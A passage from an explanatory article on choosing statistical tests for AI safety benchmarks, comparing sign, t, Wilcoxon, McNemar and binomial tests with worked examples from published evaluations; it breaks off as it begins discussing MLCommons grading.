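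The two complaints concern different null hypotheses. The strict count is right for testing whether a typical dialogue is above the reference, because ties are evidence against that. Dropping the ties gives an exact test of whether departures from the reference go mostly one way, but readers also need to know how many dialogues tied. No way of handling ties is best for every purpose, and Irle and Klosener (1980) proved in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties* that for certain hypotheses no sign test is the most powerful against every alternative.

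### Twenty-three ratings of 4

Ties can make up most of the data when raters use a short scale. In *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling*, Fei, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 35 questions about thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that can threaten sight. They started a new conversation for each question and collected one answer. Two ophthalmologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 for safety and other qualities, without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

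Fei and colleagues compared the chatbots with one another, not with a fixed reference, but a sign test can be calculated from their published counts. The reference used here is 4, the median safety rating of all five chatbots. ChatGPT-5.2 had 5 ratings above 4, 7 below and 23 equal to it. Dropping the ties leaves 5 pluses out of 12 signs and gives a p-value of 0.77. Splitting 22 of the ties evenly and dropping the odd one gives a p-value of 0.86. Gemini 3 Pro had 3 ratings above 4, 2 below and 30 equal to it. Dropping its ties leaves only five signs, too few for any result to be significant.

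Bian and colleagues pass on Wittkowski's advice to check whether ties come from rounding or from the thing being measured, because rounding hides real differences. Rounding is the more likely cause here, because the raters had written definitions for scores of 1, 3 and 5 but none for 4, which had to cover everything between generic safety advice and a clinically safe answer. Fei and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, in which ratings cluster near the top of the scale and hide differences between models. Their comparison of the five chatbots on safety had a p-value of 0.905, and they warn against reading it as proof that the chatbots are equally safe.

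### When the reference is not the halfway point

The sign test can be badly misleading for pass/fail scores. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 dialogues, which is below the reference pass rate of 90 percent. The test uses only whether each score is above or below 0.9, so the 80 passes, scored as 1, count as pluses and the 20 fails, scored as 0, count as minuses. The result wrongly places the model above the reference, with a p-value of about one in a billion.

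Each dialogue either passes or fails, so comparing its score with 0.9 only separates passes from fails. The sign test then checks whether the pass rate differs from 50 percent, and 80 percent clearly does. The right test is the exact binomial test, which compares the pass rate with 90 percent. If the true pass rate were 90 percent, 80 or fewer passes in 100 dialogues would occur about 0.2 percent of the time, so the one-sided p-value for a shortfall is about 0.002.

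The same problem can arise with ratings if the reference is an average, though it is harder to notice. The earlier model with a tail of bad dialogues had a true mean of 7.85, but nine in ten of its dialogues scored above that. Suppose an evaluator uses that mean as the reference and tests an identical copy of the model on 12 dialogues. In 89 percent of such evaluations, at least 10 of the 12 dialogues will score above the mean, and the sign test will wrongly show the copy to be significantly better than the original. A published mean is a suitable reference for a sign test only if about half of the reference model's dialogues fall on each side of it.

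### Testing the worst 5 percent

An evaluator can also use the sign test for a quantile other than the median by changing the assumed probability that a score falls below the reference from one half to another value. A quantile is the score below which a chosen share of dialogues falls. The 5 percent quantile, which separates the worst twentieth of dialogues from the rest, is often more relevant to a safety benchmark than the median.

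Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model passes 95 percent of dialogues or fewer. If the true rate were exactly 95 percent, the chance of 59 passes in 59 independent dialogues would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 0.0485. A lower rate would make that chance smaller. An evaluator who sees 59 passes in 59 dialogues can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. With 58 passes in 58, the chance is 0.051, which is slightly too high to reject it. To use the test on ratings, the evaluator first chooses a threshold, such as 7, and counts a dialogue as a pass if it scores at least that much.

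The required number of dialogues grows quickly if the evaluator allows failures or sets a stricter target. Planning to tolerate one failure raises it from 59 to 93. Rejecting a pass rate of 99 percent or less takes 299 dialogues without a failure.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every pass rate that the same exact binomial test would not reject, allowing 2.5 percent error in each direction. In the thyroid study, Fei and colleagues labelled safety ratings of 3 or lower as low or potentially concerning. ChatGPT-5.2 received 7 such ratings in 35, and Gemini 3 Pro received 2 in 35. If the questions were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the true share of low ratings would be 8 to 37 percent for ChatGPT-5.2 and 1 to 19 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These intervals are more informative about safety than the comparison with 4 because they measure how often low ratings occur and include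 the ties.

### Two models on the same dialogues

The two intervals overlap, but checking for overlap is a poor way to compare models that answered the same questions. A direct comparison requires knowing which questions each model failed. With pass/fail scores, both models can pass a question, both can fail it, or one can pass and the other fail, and only the last outcome shows a difference between them.

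McNemar's test compares the two kinds of split. Suppose an old and a new model each go through 100 scenarios. Both pass 80 and both fail 8. The new model alone passes 10, and the old model alone passes 2. The paired difference is zero in 88 scenarios, +1 in 10 and −1 in 2, so a sign test on the differences compares 10 with 2 and again gives 0.039. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The common textbook form uses the squared normal approximation described by McGill University:

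(|r − s| − 1)² / (r + s)

where r and s are the numbers of splits in each direction. Here it is 49/12, or 4.08, and the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom turns that into a p-value of 0.043.

The new model's pass rate is 90 percent, 8 points higher than the reference's 82. If the same twelve splits had occurred among 10,000 scenarios, the p-value would still be 0.039, but the gain would be less than a tenth of a point. Evaluators should therefore report the difference in pass rates with the p-value.

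Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used the test in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a language model with 27 billion parameters tools to inspect and change its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without any training. They measured accuracy on mathematics problems rather than safety. In one experiment, they overwrote part of a copy of the model with noise and asked the undamaged model to repair it. The damaged copy solved none of 200 new problems, and after the repair it solved 66.

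Fan and colleagues counted only problems that exactly one version solved, because the same weights and random seed can still produce different answers. Some results would therefore change even if the edit had no effect, but those changes would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. All 66 changes went from wrong to right, giving a one-sided p-value below 10⁻¹⁹.

This is overwhelming evidence that the edit helped, but not that it restored the model. The repaired copy solved only a third of the problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5 percent. In the same experiment with smaller models, the copies solved nothing before or after their edits, so all 200 problems were ties and a sign test had no differences to count.

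When the model edited its undamaged weights, the effect was much smaller. Fan and colleagues compared the original and edited versions on 490 problems, with each version answering every problem eight times. Only the edited version was right in 289 pairs of answers, and only the original was right in 247. The edited version was therefore right 1.1 percentage points more often, and a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.038. A two-sided test would give 0.077, so the result is significant only because they had chosen the direction before running the evaluation.

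Fan and colleagues relied on a permutation test for that comparison rather than the sign test. Eight answers to one problem may succeed or fail together, which would break the sign test's assumption of independent signs. They averaged the eight differences for each problem, randomly flipped the signs of the 490 averages 100,000 times, and checked how often the flipped data showed as large a gain. The test, which they had also chosen in advance, gave 0.038 as well. They used it again for edits from later sessions, including their largest reported gain, 6.6 points.

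## When should a t-test be used, and when a sign test?

A t-test suits a claim about the average score, and a sign test suits a claim about how often the model does better than the reference. An evaluator should therefore decide which claim to make before choosing a test. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the two tests usually agree in direction, and the choice mainly affects power. If a few dialogues go badly wrong, the tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

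### Ten good dialogues and two severe failures

Suppose a model gets these scores in 12 dialogues, on a scale from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 7:

8.0, 8.2, 7.9, 8.4, 8.1, 7.6, 8.3, 7.8, 8.5, 7.7, 2.0, 1.5

The twelve scores add up to 84, so their mean is exactly 7, the pass mark. The t-test therefore gives t = 0 and a p-value of 1, which is no evidence of a difference from the pass mark. Ten scores are above 7 and two are below, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.039. By that test, the model scores above the pass mark significantly more often than below it.

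Both results are right. The ten good dialogues are a total of 10.5 points above the pass mark and the two bad ones are a total of 10.5 points below it, so the mean is 7. But most users would have one of the good conversations. The 95 percent t interval for the mean, 5.4 to 8.6, includes 7, while the sign test's interval for the median, 7.6 to 8.3, is entirely above it.

For safety, the two failures matter more than either test result. A model that scored close to 7 in every dialogue would have the same mean, and a model whose two lowest scores were 6.9 would have the same sign-test result, but either would be much safer than this one. High scores in other dialogues don't make up for one that does serious harm, so the evaluator should count seriously harmful dialogues directly. With two failures in 12 dialogues, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the true failure rate is 2 to 48 percent,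 so the sample is too small to show that failures are rare.

In real evaluations, too, models with high average scores sometimes fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a round of testing in which every answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for safety, and the models' means ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. A mean of 0.97 could come from complete failures in 3 percent of answers or half-failures in 6 percent, and a test on the mean cannot distinguish these cases.

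### Half the dialogues just below the mark

The tests can also disagree the other way round. Suppose six dialogues score 9.0 and six score 6.9. The mean is 7.95, t is about 3.0 and the p-value is 0.012, so the t-test puts the model above the pass mark. The sign test counts six pluses and six minuses, which gives a p-value of 1. The t-test's p-value is only approximate for scores like these, but trying every way of flipping the signs of the differences, as Fisher did with Darwin's plants, gives 0.031, also below 0.05.

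Which result is useful depends on what 7 means. If it is a rough standard of quality, 6.9 is practically as good, and the model scores well above 7 in half of its dialogues and only slightly below it in the rest. If a company has to send every dialogue below 7 to a human reviewer, half of the dialogues need review, which the mean doesn't show.

Some researchers test both the level of the ratings and the frequency of problematic answers. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) uses a chi-square test to compare the share of problematic answers across chatbots, and a rank test for several groups to compare their numerical ratings. Readers can then see whether a chatbot with good ratings also gives few problematic answers.

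*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that editing a language model shifts its output in the predicted direction on more than half of the questions. This claim concerns only how often the output shifts, so the natural choice is a one-sided exact binomial test against one half, which is a sign test with ties counted against the claim. A setting passes only if the p-value is below 0.01 in all three comparisons. A t-test on the average shift would support a weaker claim, because a few very large shifts could produce a high average on their own.

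Sometimes the available reference rules out the sign test. *Beyond human expertise* uses two-sample t-tests to compare ChatGPT's average assessments of suicide risk with norms from 379 people trained in mental health professions. A sign test would require counting how often ChatGPT's rating was above an individual professional's, and a table of averages doesn't show that.

The choice matters least for two models with pass/fail scores on the same dialogues. The average paired difference is zero exactly when each model is equally likely to be the only one that passes, so the t-test and the sign test have the same null hypothesis. In the earlier example, where the new model did better in 10 of 100 scenarios and the old one did better in 2, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.020 and the sign test 0.039. *Safety Game* (2025) uses McNemar's test to compare methods of picking safe answers to the 11,435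 English questions in SafetyBench.

### The Wilcoxon test as a compromise

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses more of the data than the sign test and less than the t-test. The evaluator ranks the dialogues by how far their scores are from the reference, giving rank 1 to the closest, then adds up the ranks separately for scores above and below it. If the scores are symmetric around the reference, each rank is equally likely to belong to a score above or below the reference.

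In the Wilcoxon test on the first data set, the ten good dialogues have ranks 1 to 10 because they are all within 1.5 points of the pass mark. The two failures are 5.0 and 5.5 points below the mark, so they have ranks 11 and 12, which add up to 23. There are 4,096 ways to assign the 12 ranks to the two sides, and in 478 of them the ranks below the mark add up to 23 or less. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 956/4,096, or 0.233. In the reverse example, with six scores of 9.0 and six of 6.9, the p-value is about 0.16. Neither result is significant, and both p-values lie between those of the t-test and the sign test.

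The Wilcoxon test accounts for the severity of a failure only through the rank of its distance from the pass mark. If the two failures had scored 5.4 and 5.3 instead of 2.0 and 1.5, they would still be the furthest from the pass mark, and the p-value would still be 0.233, but the mean would rise from 7.0 to 7.6, and t from 0 to 1.91. The Wilcoxon test's robustness to outliers can therefore be a drawback in a safety benchmark, where the outliers may be the reason for the evaluation.

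The Wilcoxon test also has a less obvious weakness. It tests the mean and the median only if the scores are symmetric, in which case the two are equal. The total of 55 is also the number of pairs of dialogues, out of 78, whose average score is above 7, counting each dialogue as a pair with itself. The test is therefore about whether two dialogues picked at random are more likely to average above the reference than below it, which hardly anyone wants to know about a chatbot.

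The Wilcoxon test is better suited to paired differences. If two models behave identically on every scenario, swapping their names changes nothing, so the differences between their scores must be symmetric around zero. This makes the test a valid check of whether the models behave identically, even if each model's own scores are very skewed. However, if the test rejects, the models' scores could differ in the shape of their distribution rather than in their average.

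### Which test needs fewer dialogues?

When the scores are symmetric, the t-test and the sign test are about the same central value, and the evaluator can choose the more powerful one. Statisticians compare tests by their relative efficiency. If the sign test has an efficiency of one half relative to the t-test, it needs twice as many dialogues to detect the same small difference. Its efficiency is

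4 × SD² × f²

where f is the height of the distribution's density curve at the median. The height matters because a small improvement in the model changes a dialogue's sign only if its score was just below the reference. The more scores there are near the reference, the more signs change.

For normally distributed scores, the formula gives 2/π, or about 0.64. For scores spread evenly between two limits (a uniform distribution), it gives 1/3, because relatively few scores are near the middle. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, it gives 2, so the sign test is more efficient.

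Suppose an evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true mean 0.3 SD above the reference, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The t-test needs about 90 dialogues. If scores are normally distributed, 61.8 percent of dialogues score above the reference, and the sign test needs about 139 dialogues to distinguish this from 50 percent.

| Shape of the scores | Sign test's efficiency | Wilcoxon test's efficiency | Dialogues for the t-test | Dialogues for the sign test |
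|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 1.00 | about 90 | about 260 |
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.95 | about 90 | about 139 |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 1.50 | about 90 | about 64 |

These figures are approximations, and the exact sign test needs a few more dialogues because its p-value can take only certain values. The Laplace figure is 64 rather than 45 because the sign test's efficiency of 2 relative to the t-test holds only for very small differences, and a difference of 0.3 SD extends beyond the sharpest part of the distribution's peak.

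For symmetric, continuous scores, the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test is never below 0.864, so it never requires many more observations than the t-test and sometimes requires far fewer. This is a good reason to use it when symmetry is plausible.

These figures don't help with a lopsided distribution, where the mean and the median are different. The sign test tests the median, so its power is no use to an evaluator who cares about the mean. In the first data set, the sign test was significant and the t-test was not, and more dialogues wouldn't make the tests agree. If the model kept producing scores in the same proportions, the sign test's p-value would shrink towards zero and the mean would stay at 7.

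### Can ratings be averaged?

The t-test assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same, which is disputable for ratings. A judge who gives 5 for an excellent answer, 4 for a good one and 3 for a mediocre one has only put the answers in order. Statisticians call such ratings ordinal.

The difference can reverse a result. Suppose 65 of 100 dialogues get a 5, the other 35 get a 3, and the reference is 4. The mean is 4.3 and t is 3.13, so the model is significantly above the reference. Now suppose the evaluator decides that a drop from 4 to 3 should count three times as much as a rise from 4 to 5, and recodes the 3s as 1s. The order of the answers is the same, but the mean is now 3.6 and t is −2.09, so the model is significantly below the reference. The sign test compares 65 with 35 in both cases and gives a p-value of 0.004.

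*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, offers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for ordinal metrics. This is common advice, but it solves only part of the problem, because the test ranks distances from the reference. Its result therefore depends on whether a 3 is further from 4 than a 5 is. With the original codes, all 100 distances are equal and the dialogues above the reference have the larger rank total. After the recoding, the 35 low dialogues have the highest ranks and the larger total. The sign test is the only one of the three tests that depends just on the order of the scores.

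Averaging is still defensible if the evaluator accepts that one 5 and one 3 on this scale are worth the same as two 4s. This may be close enough for the helpfulness of ordinary answers, but it often isn't for safety. Cao and colleagues avoid this assumption within a dialogue by using its lowest turn rating, which requires only that the ratings have an order, but they rely on it when they average the dialogue scores.

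An average score can also be one that few responses come close to. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) sent 80 invented messages about unhealthy behaviour to six language models. Each model answered every message with no system prompt, with a prompt to be supportive, and with a prompt to validate the user's feelings strongly, giving 1,440 responses. GPT-4o rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on six qualities. Any response containing specific tips that could help someone do harm received a 0 on the safety qualities.

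For ethical safety, the mean fell from 1.44 without a system prompt to 1.06 with the strongly validating one. On a three-point scale, the mean and SD together determine how many responses got each rating. The SD under the validating prompt was 0.97. If the SDs describe individual responses, as their size suggests, about 44 percent got a 0, 50 percent got a 2 and only 6 percent got a 1 ("partial or mixed"), even though the mean was close to 1. Without a system prompt, about a quarter got a 0. The rise in the share of 0s is easier to interpret than a fall of 0.38 points in the mean, and closer to what a developer of a well-being chatbot needs to know.

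Ratings at opposite extremes caused more trouble in a study by Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025). *The Greatest Good Benchmark* asked 15 models to rate nine moral statements from 1 to 7, such as that innocent people must sometimes die to save more lives. Each statement had six wordings, and each model answered every wording ten times. The study used t-tests to compare the models' mean ratings with those of ordinary people, whose means were 3.65 for statements about helping everyone impartially and 3.31 for statements about causing harm for a greater good. Most models differed significantly from people, typically accepting harm less and endorsing impartial helping more.

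Five of the 30 means were left out because the models had contradicted themselves, for example by strongly agreeing with a statement and then strongly disagreeing with it. Falcon-40B's ratings on impartial helping had an SD of 2.76, close to the SD of 3 for a model that split its answers evenly between 1 and 7. The evenly split model would have a mean of 4.0. With 300 independent answers, a t-test against a fixed value of 3.65 would give a p-value of 0.045, which would seem to show that the model is more impartial than people are. A sign test would count 150 answers on each side and find no difference. Neither test would show that the model had no stable view.

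Leaving out those means was therefore reasonable, but the method for choosing them is less convincing. Marraffini and colleagues chose the cut-off from a histogram of the variances and acknowledge that no further analysis supports it. Some of their wordings also reverse the scale, so a model that always answered "7" would get scores at both extremes after rescoring. High variance might then reflect a habit of picking one number rather than moral inconsistency. Reporting how many answers fell on each side of the reference for each wording would help readers distinguish the two.

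### Letting a normality check choose

Many researchers choose the test by first running a Shapiro-Wilk test on the scores. Its null hypothesis is that the scores come from a normal distribution. They use a t-test if this hypothesis isn't rejected and a rank test if it is. *To test or not to test* (Rochon, Gondan and Kieser, 2012) describes this two-stage procedure as widely accepted for comparing two groups. *Spark-LLM-Eval* partly automates the choice by recommending a test based on the type of metric, the sample size and a Shapiro-Wilk check.

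*Statistical Conclusion Validity*, a review of common statistical errors, warns against testing assumptions before choosing a test, though most introductory textbooks recommend it. It says decades of studies have shown that this severely distorts the rates of false positives and missed differences.

Suppose, for example, that the earlier model's good dialogues now have normally distributed scores with a mean of 8.5 and an SD of 0.3, while one dialogue in ten still scores 2. The model's true mean is then 7.85. A t-test on 12 dialogues against that mean again rejects the true null hypothesis in about 28 percent of samples, mostly those that contain no bad dialogues.

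The normality check usually misses this problem in samples without a bad dialogue. These samples are normal, so 95 percent of them pass the check and go on to the misleading t-test. Of all samples, 38 percent contain exactly one bad dialogue. These fail the check, and the evaluator turns to the Wilcoxon test. The bad dialogue has rank 12, but the other 11 dialogues are usually all above the reference, which gives a p-value of 0.034. The two-stage procedure rejects in more than 60 percent of samples, over twice as often as the t-test alone.

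Rejecting the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis is correct here, because the scores aren't symmetric around 7.85. The error is reading that rejection as a conclusion about the mean. Using a normality check to choose the test can therefore change the question being tested as well as the method of calculation, and the evaluator may not notice.

The check is also least useful in small samples, where evaluators need it most, because it misses all but gross departures from normality. In large samples it detects even trivial departures, although the t-test usually works well by then. Ratings on a seven-point scale can never be exactly normal, so with enough of them the check will always reject normality.

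### Four hundred ratings at the bottom of the scale

Dialogue safety benchmarks that report a one-sample t-test or a sign test against a reference are hard to find. The nearest published example is a psychology paper, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), which tested whether language models condemn reasoning that they use themselves. In one part, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reference was the neutral midpoint, 4.

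Vitali and Banaji had planned one-sample t-tests for their first pilot study, with 210 responses from each model and 199 from people. The Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for all three groups, so they reported Wilcoxon tests first and the planned t-tests alongside them. Every group was below the midpoint on both kinds of test.

The change of test made no difference because the results were so extreme. People's ratings averaged 2.28 (SD 1.41), which gives a t of about −17 against the midpoint, and GPT-4o's averaged 1.81 (SD 0.33), which gives a t of about −96. With around 200 ratings per group, departures from normality could not have produced these values. Reporting both tests was still good practice, because readers can see that the finding doesn't depend on the change of test.

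In Vitali and Banaji's main study, each model first solved a similar probability problem and then rated Person X. Claude gave the lowest rating for "fair" and "just" in all 840 responses, so the SD was zero and a t-test was impossible. The Wilcoxon test is still defined, although they treat it as undefined. Because all 840 differences are equal, their ranks tie and the test becomes a sign test with 840 minuses and no pluses, which is overwhelmingly significant. However, the 840 responses are repeated answers to eight versions of the same script, so this result shows how reliably Claude reacts to that script rather than how it judges people in general.

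The human ratings in the main study are less clear-cut. Their medians ranged from 3 to 4 across the four qualities, so the median rating was neutral on at least one. All four were still significantly below the midpoint in the Wilcoxon test, with p-values under 0.001, because the usual version of the test drops neutral ratings. Such a result can fairly be read as showing that people who took a side mostly disapproved, but not that most people disapproved overall.

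### When the check gives different tests to the same question

Lalwani and Salam also used the Shapiro-Wilk test to choose their statistical tests. They averaged the four safety ratings of each response and then averaged over the six models, which left one safety score per message under each system prompt. If the scores for all three prompts passed the normality check, they compared means with an analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to several conditions. Otherwise they used a Friedman test, which compares ranks. For follow-up comparisons between two prompts, they chose between paired t-tests and Wilcoxon tests in the same way.

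As a result, they tested means for messages about work stress and about body image, and ranks for messages about loneliness and about substance use. Safety differed significantly between prompts in all four areas, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of test. But readers cannot use the test statistics to compare the strength of the effect across areas, since the F value of 31.12 for work stress and the chi-squared value of 24.48 for loneliness measure different things. Choosing one test for all four areas in advance would have avoided this.

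A normality check on very few values is harder to defend. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models can tell which stereotypes people in the United States, the Netherlands and China recognise. They ran each setting with five random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's output. To compare two settings, they ran a Shapiro-Wilk test on the five results and then used a one-sided paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test.

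With five pairs, the lowest possible one-sided p-value in a Wilcoxon test is 1/32, or 0.031, and it occurs only if all five differences favour the same setting. The next lowest is 0.0625, so at the 5 percent level the Wilcoxon test is equivalent to a sign test that requires a unanimous result. The t-test does not require unanimity. If four seeds show gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the fifth shows a loss of 0.5, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.036 and the Wilcoxon test gives 0.0625. If a normality check is used to choose between the two tests, the significance of this result depends on that check, which has little power to detect non-normality in five numbers.

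Reporting the five differences would be simpler. A reader can quickly see whether all five seeds agree, which is easier to interpret than a p-value whose meaning depends on an earlier test. Either way, the result covers only the variation between seeds, not what would happen with other stereotypes.

### Choosing in advance

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing down the claim before collecting any scores. "The mean score is above 7" calls for a t-test, and "more than half of dialogues score above 7" calls for a sign test. Running several tests and reporting whichever is significant raises the false-positive rate above 5 percent. Reporting a second test as a check is fine if the evaluator names the main one in advance and reports both results, as Vitali and Banaji did. A safety evaluation should also report the number of severe failures, using a threshold for "severe" set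 in advance.

| What the evaluator wants to claim | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The average score is above a fixed reference | One-sample t-test | A small sample may miss a tail of bad dialogues |
| Most dialogues score above the reference | Sign test, with ties counted against the claim | It ignores how bad the low scores are |
| Scores that differ from the reference are mostly above it | Sign test, with ties dropped | A few dialogues may decide the result if most are ties |
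| The centre of a symmetric distribution is above the reference | Wilcoxon test, or a t-test if the tails are short | With lopsided scores, the Wilcoxon result concerns neither mean nor median |
| The pass rate is above a required level, such as 90 percent | Exact binomial test against that level | A sign test would compare the rate with 50 percent |
| One of two models passes more of the same dialogues | McNemar's test | A small p-value can go with a tiny difference in pass rates |
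| Severe failures are rare | Exact binomial test or Clopper-Pearson interval on the number of failures | A few dozen dialogues cannot support the claim |

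## Is the reference a fixed number or another measurement?

The one-sample t-test and the sign test both treat the reference as exact. That suits a scale midpoint or a chosen pass mark, but not the average score of 20 therapists or of another model, which would have been different with other therapists or other dialogues. A pass mark can also be a measurement, as when a company sets it at last year's average score, and it then includes any error in that average.

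### What a measured reference costs

Suppose an evaluator scores n dialogues from a model, and the reference is the mean of m separate dialogues from another model. If single scores have the same variance σ² for both models, the tested model's mean has a variance of σ²/n and the reference has a variance of σ²/m. The variances of independent means add up, so the variance of the gap between them is

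σ²/n + σ²/m = (σ²/n) × (1 + n/m)

The one-sample t-test assumes a variance of only σ²/n. The true variance is 1 + n/m times as large, so chance produces large values of t more often than the test allows for. With large samples, a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null hypothesis this often:

| Model dialogues per reference dialogue (n/m) | True variance divided by assumed variance | False-positive rate |
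|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 6 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 17 percent |
| 10 | 11 | 55 percent |

Treating the reference as a fixed number raises the false-positive rate only slightly if the reference comes from ten times as many dialogues as the evaluation. But if the reference comes from 100 dialogues, increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 dialogues raises the false-positive rate from 17 to 55 percent, because the extra dialogues reduce the error in the tested model's score but not the error in the reference.

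These rates are averages over all the values that the reference might have taken. But a paper publishes only one value, and every test against it shares that value's error. If the reference and each later evaluation use the same number of dialogues, and the published value is two standard errors too low, about half of the models that are exactly as good as the reference model will test as significantly better. Several such results would look like independent confirmation, even though they all result from the error in the same reference sample.

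The sign test has the same problem. If the reference is a median estimated from m dialogues, an error in that median changes the share of the tested model's dialogues that score above it. When both models' scores have the same distribution and the samples are large, the variance of this share again grows by a factor of 1 + n/m.

### Counting both errors

A two-sample t-test includes the error in the reference. It divides the gap between the means by

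√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two means. Miller notes that an analyst can do this with two separately published results, even if the two teams used different random subsets of the questions. Welch's version of the test uses this formula and doesn't require the two models' scores to have equal variances.

In the earlier example, 12 dialogues had a mean score of 7.6 and an SD of 0.8, and the p-value against a pass mark of 7.0 was 0.025. Suppose 7.0 is instead another model's mean on 12 other dialogues, also with an SD of 0.8. The standard error then rises from 0.23 to 0.33 and the p-value rises to 0.080, so the gap of 0.6 points is no longer significant.

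The change can be larger for pass/fail scores. A model that passed 15 of 20 dialogues differed significantly from a known pass rate of 50 percent (p = 0.041). But if the 50 percent came from another model that passed 10 of 20 dialogues, Fisher's exact test, which compares two observed pass rates, gives p = 0.19.

These corrections need more than the reference's average. For a pass rate, the number of dialogues is enough, because the rate determines the SD. For ratings, the evaluator also needs the SD or the standard error. If a paper reports neither, the evaluator can assume the worst case. Scores between 1 and 10 can't have a true SD above 4.5, so the standard error of a mean from 100 independent dialogues is at most 0.45 points. This is usually far too pessimistic, but a gap that is significant under this assumption would also be significant with the true standard error.

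A test can also draw new outputs from the reference model, so that their random variation is part of the calculation. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar draw the same number of outputs under two conditions, such as two versions of a prompt. They compare how similar the outputs are within one condition and between the two, then repeatedly shuffle the pooled outputs to find how large a difference chance would produce. When they applied this method to the distance between eight language models and a reference model, the p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.67. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of outputs have the same distribution, so a small p-value shows that a model's outputs differ from the reference model's, but not that the model is less safe.

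### The same scenarios for both models

When an evaluator can run the reference model, it is better to give both models the same scenarios. The evaluator can then compare the paired differences with zero in a one-sample t-test, which is called a paired t-test. Zero has no measurement error, and the differences already include the errors of both models.

How much this helps depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, ρ. It is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly from scenario to scenario, and 0 if they are unrelated. If both models' scores have variance σ², the variance of the mean difference is

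2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

An evaluator who instead tests the model's scores against the reference model's mean as if it were exact assumes a variance of σ²/n, which is correct only when ρ is 0.5. When the correlation is lower, the false-positive rate is too high, at about 10 percent for a correlation of 0.3 and 17 percent for zero. When the correlation is higher, the test is too strict. At 0.8 it rejects a true null hypothesis only about 0.2 percent of the time, so it also misses many real differences.

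The same gap of 0.6 points can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on where the 7.0 came from:

| Source of the reference value 7.0 | Test | Standard error | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen pass mark | One-sample t-test | 0.23 | 0.025 |
| Another model on 12 other dialogues | Two-sample t-test | 0.33 | 0.080 |
| Another model on the same 12 scenarios, ρ = 0.2 | Paired t-test | 0.29 | 0.065 |
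| Another model on the same 12 scenarios, ρ = 0.8 | Paired t-test | 0.15 | 0.002 |

Miller recommends pairing where practicable. He expects even unrelated models' scores to be positively correlated, because models partly agree on which questions are hard, and he calls the resulting gain in precision "free". Pairing requires both models' scores on each question, but no extra questions. He also asks for reports to include the correlation, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error from the two models' separate standard errors.

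His worked example understates the gain from pairing. For two models with a correlation of 0.5, he says pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula and the one above both give a cut of one half, from 1/6 to 1/12. When the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation.

The correlation is likely to be lower for dialogues than for exam questions. In SafeDialBench every model replies to the same stored conversation, which should keep the scores fairly close. With a simulated user, as in MindEval, two dialogues can start from the same profile but diverge after the first reply. Random variation in the replies also lowers the correlation, because the two models don't share it. Running each scenario several times and averaging the scores reduces that variation. Pairing is still valid at a low correlation, but it gains little over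 the two-sample test.

### Signs on pairs

Pairing the model's scores with the reference model's changes the standard error of a t-test but not what is being tested, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. In a sign test, pairing does change what is being tested. A paired sign test checks whether the model beats the reference model on more than half of the scenarios where their scores differ, whereas a sign test against the reference model's mean checks whether more than half of the model's dialogues score above that mean.

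A sign test on paired scores and a sign test against the reference model's mean can give opposite answers. Suppose the reference model scores 9.0 on ten scenarios and 2.0 on two very hard ones, so its mean is 7.83. The tested model scores 8.5 on the first ten and 1.5 on the other two. It is worse on all 12 scenarios, and the paired sign test gives a p-value of 0.0005. But ten of its 12 scores are above 7.83, so the sign test against the mean puts it above the reference, with a p-value of 0.039. Only the paired result is evidence of which model is better, so an evaluator with both models' scores has no reason to run the other test.

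### How MLCommons grades against reference models

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, has built its safety benchmarks around reference models. These benchmarks score single replies rather than dialogues, but the statistical problem is the same. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. An automated judge marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

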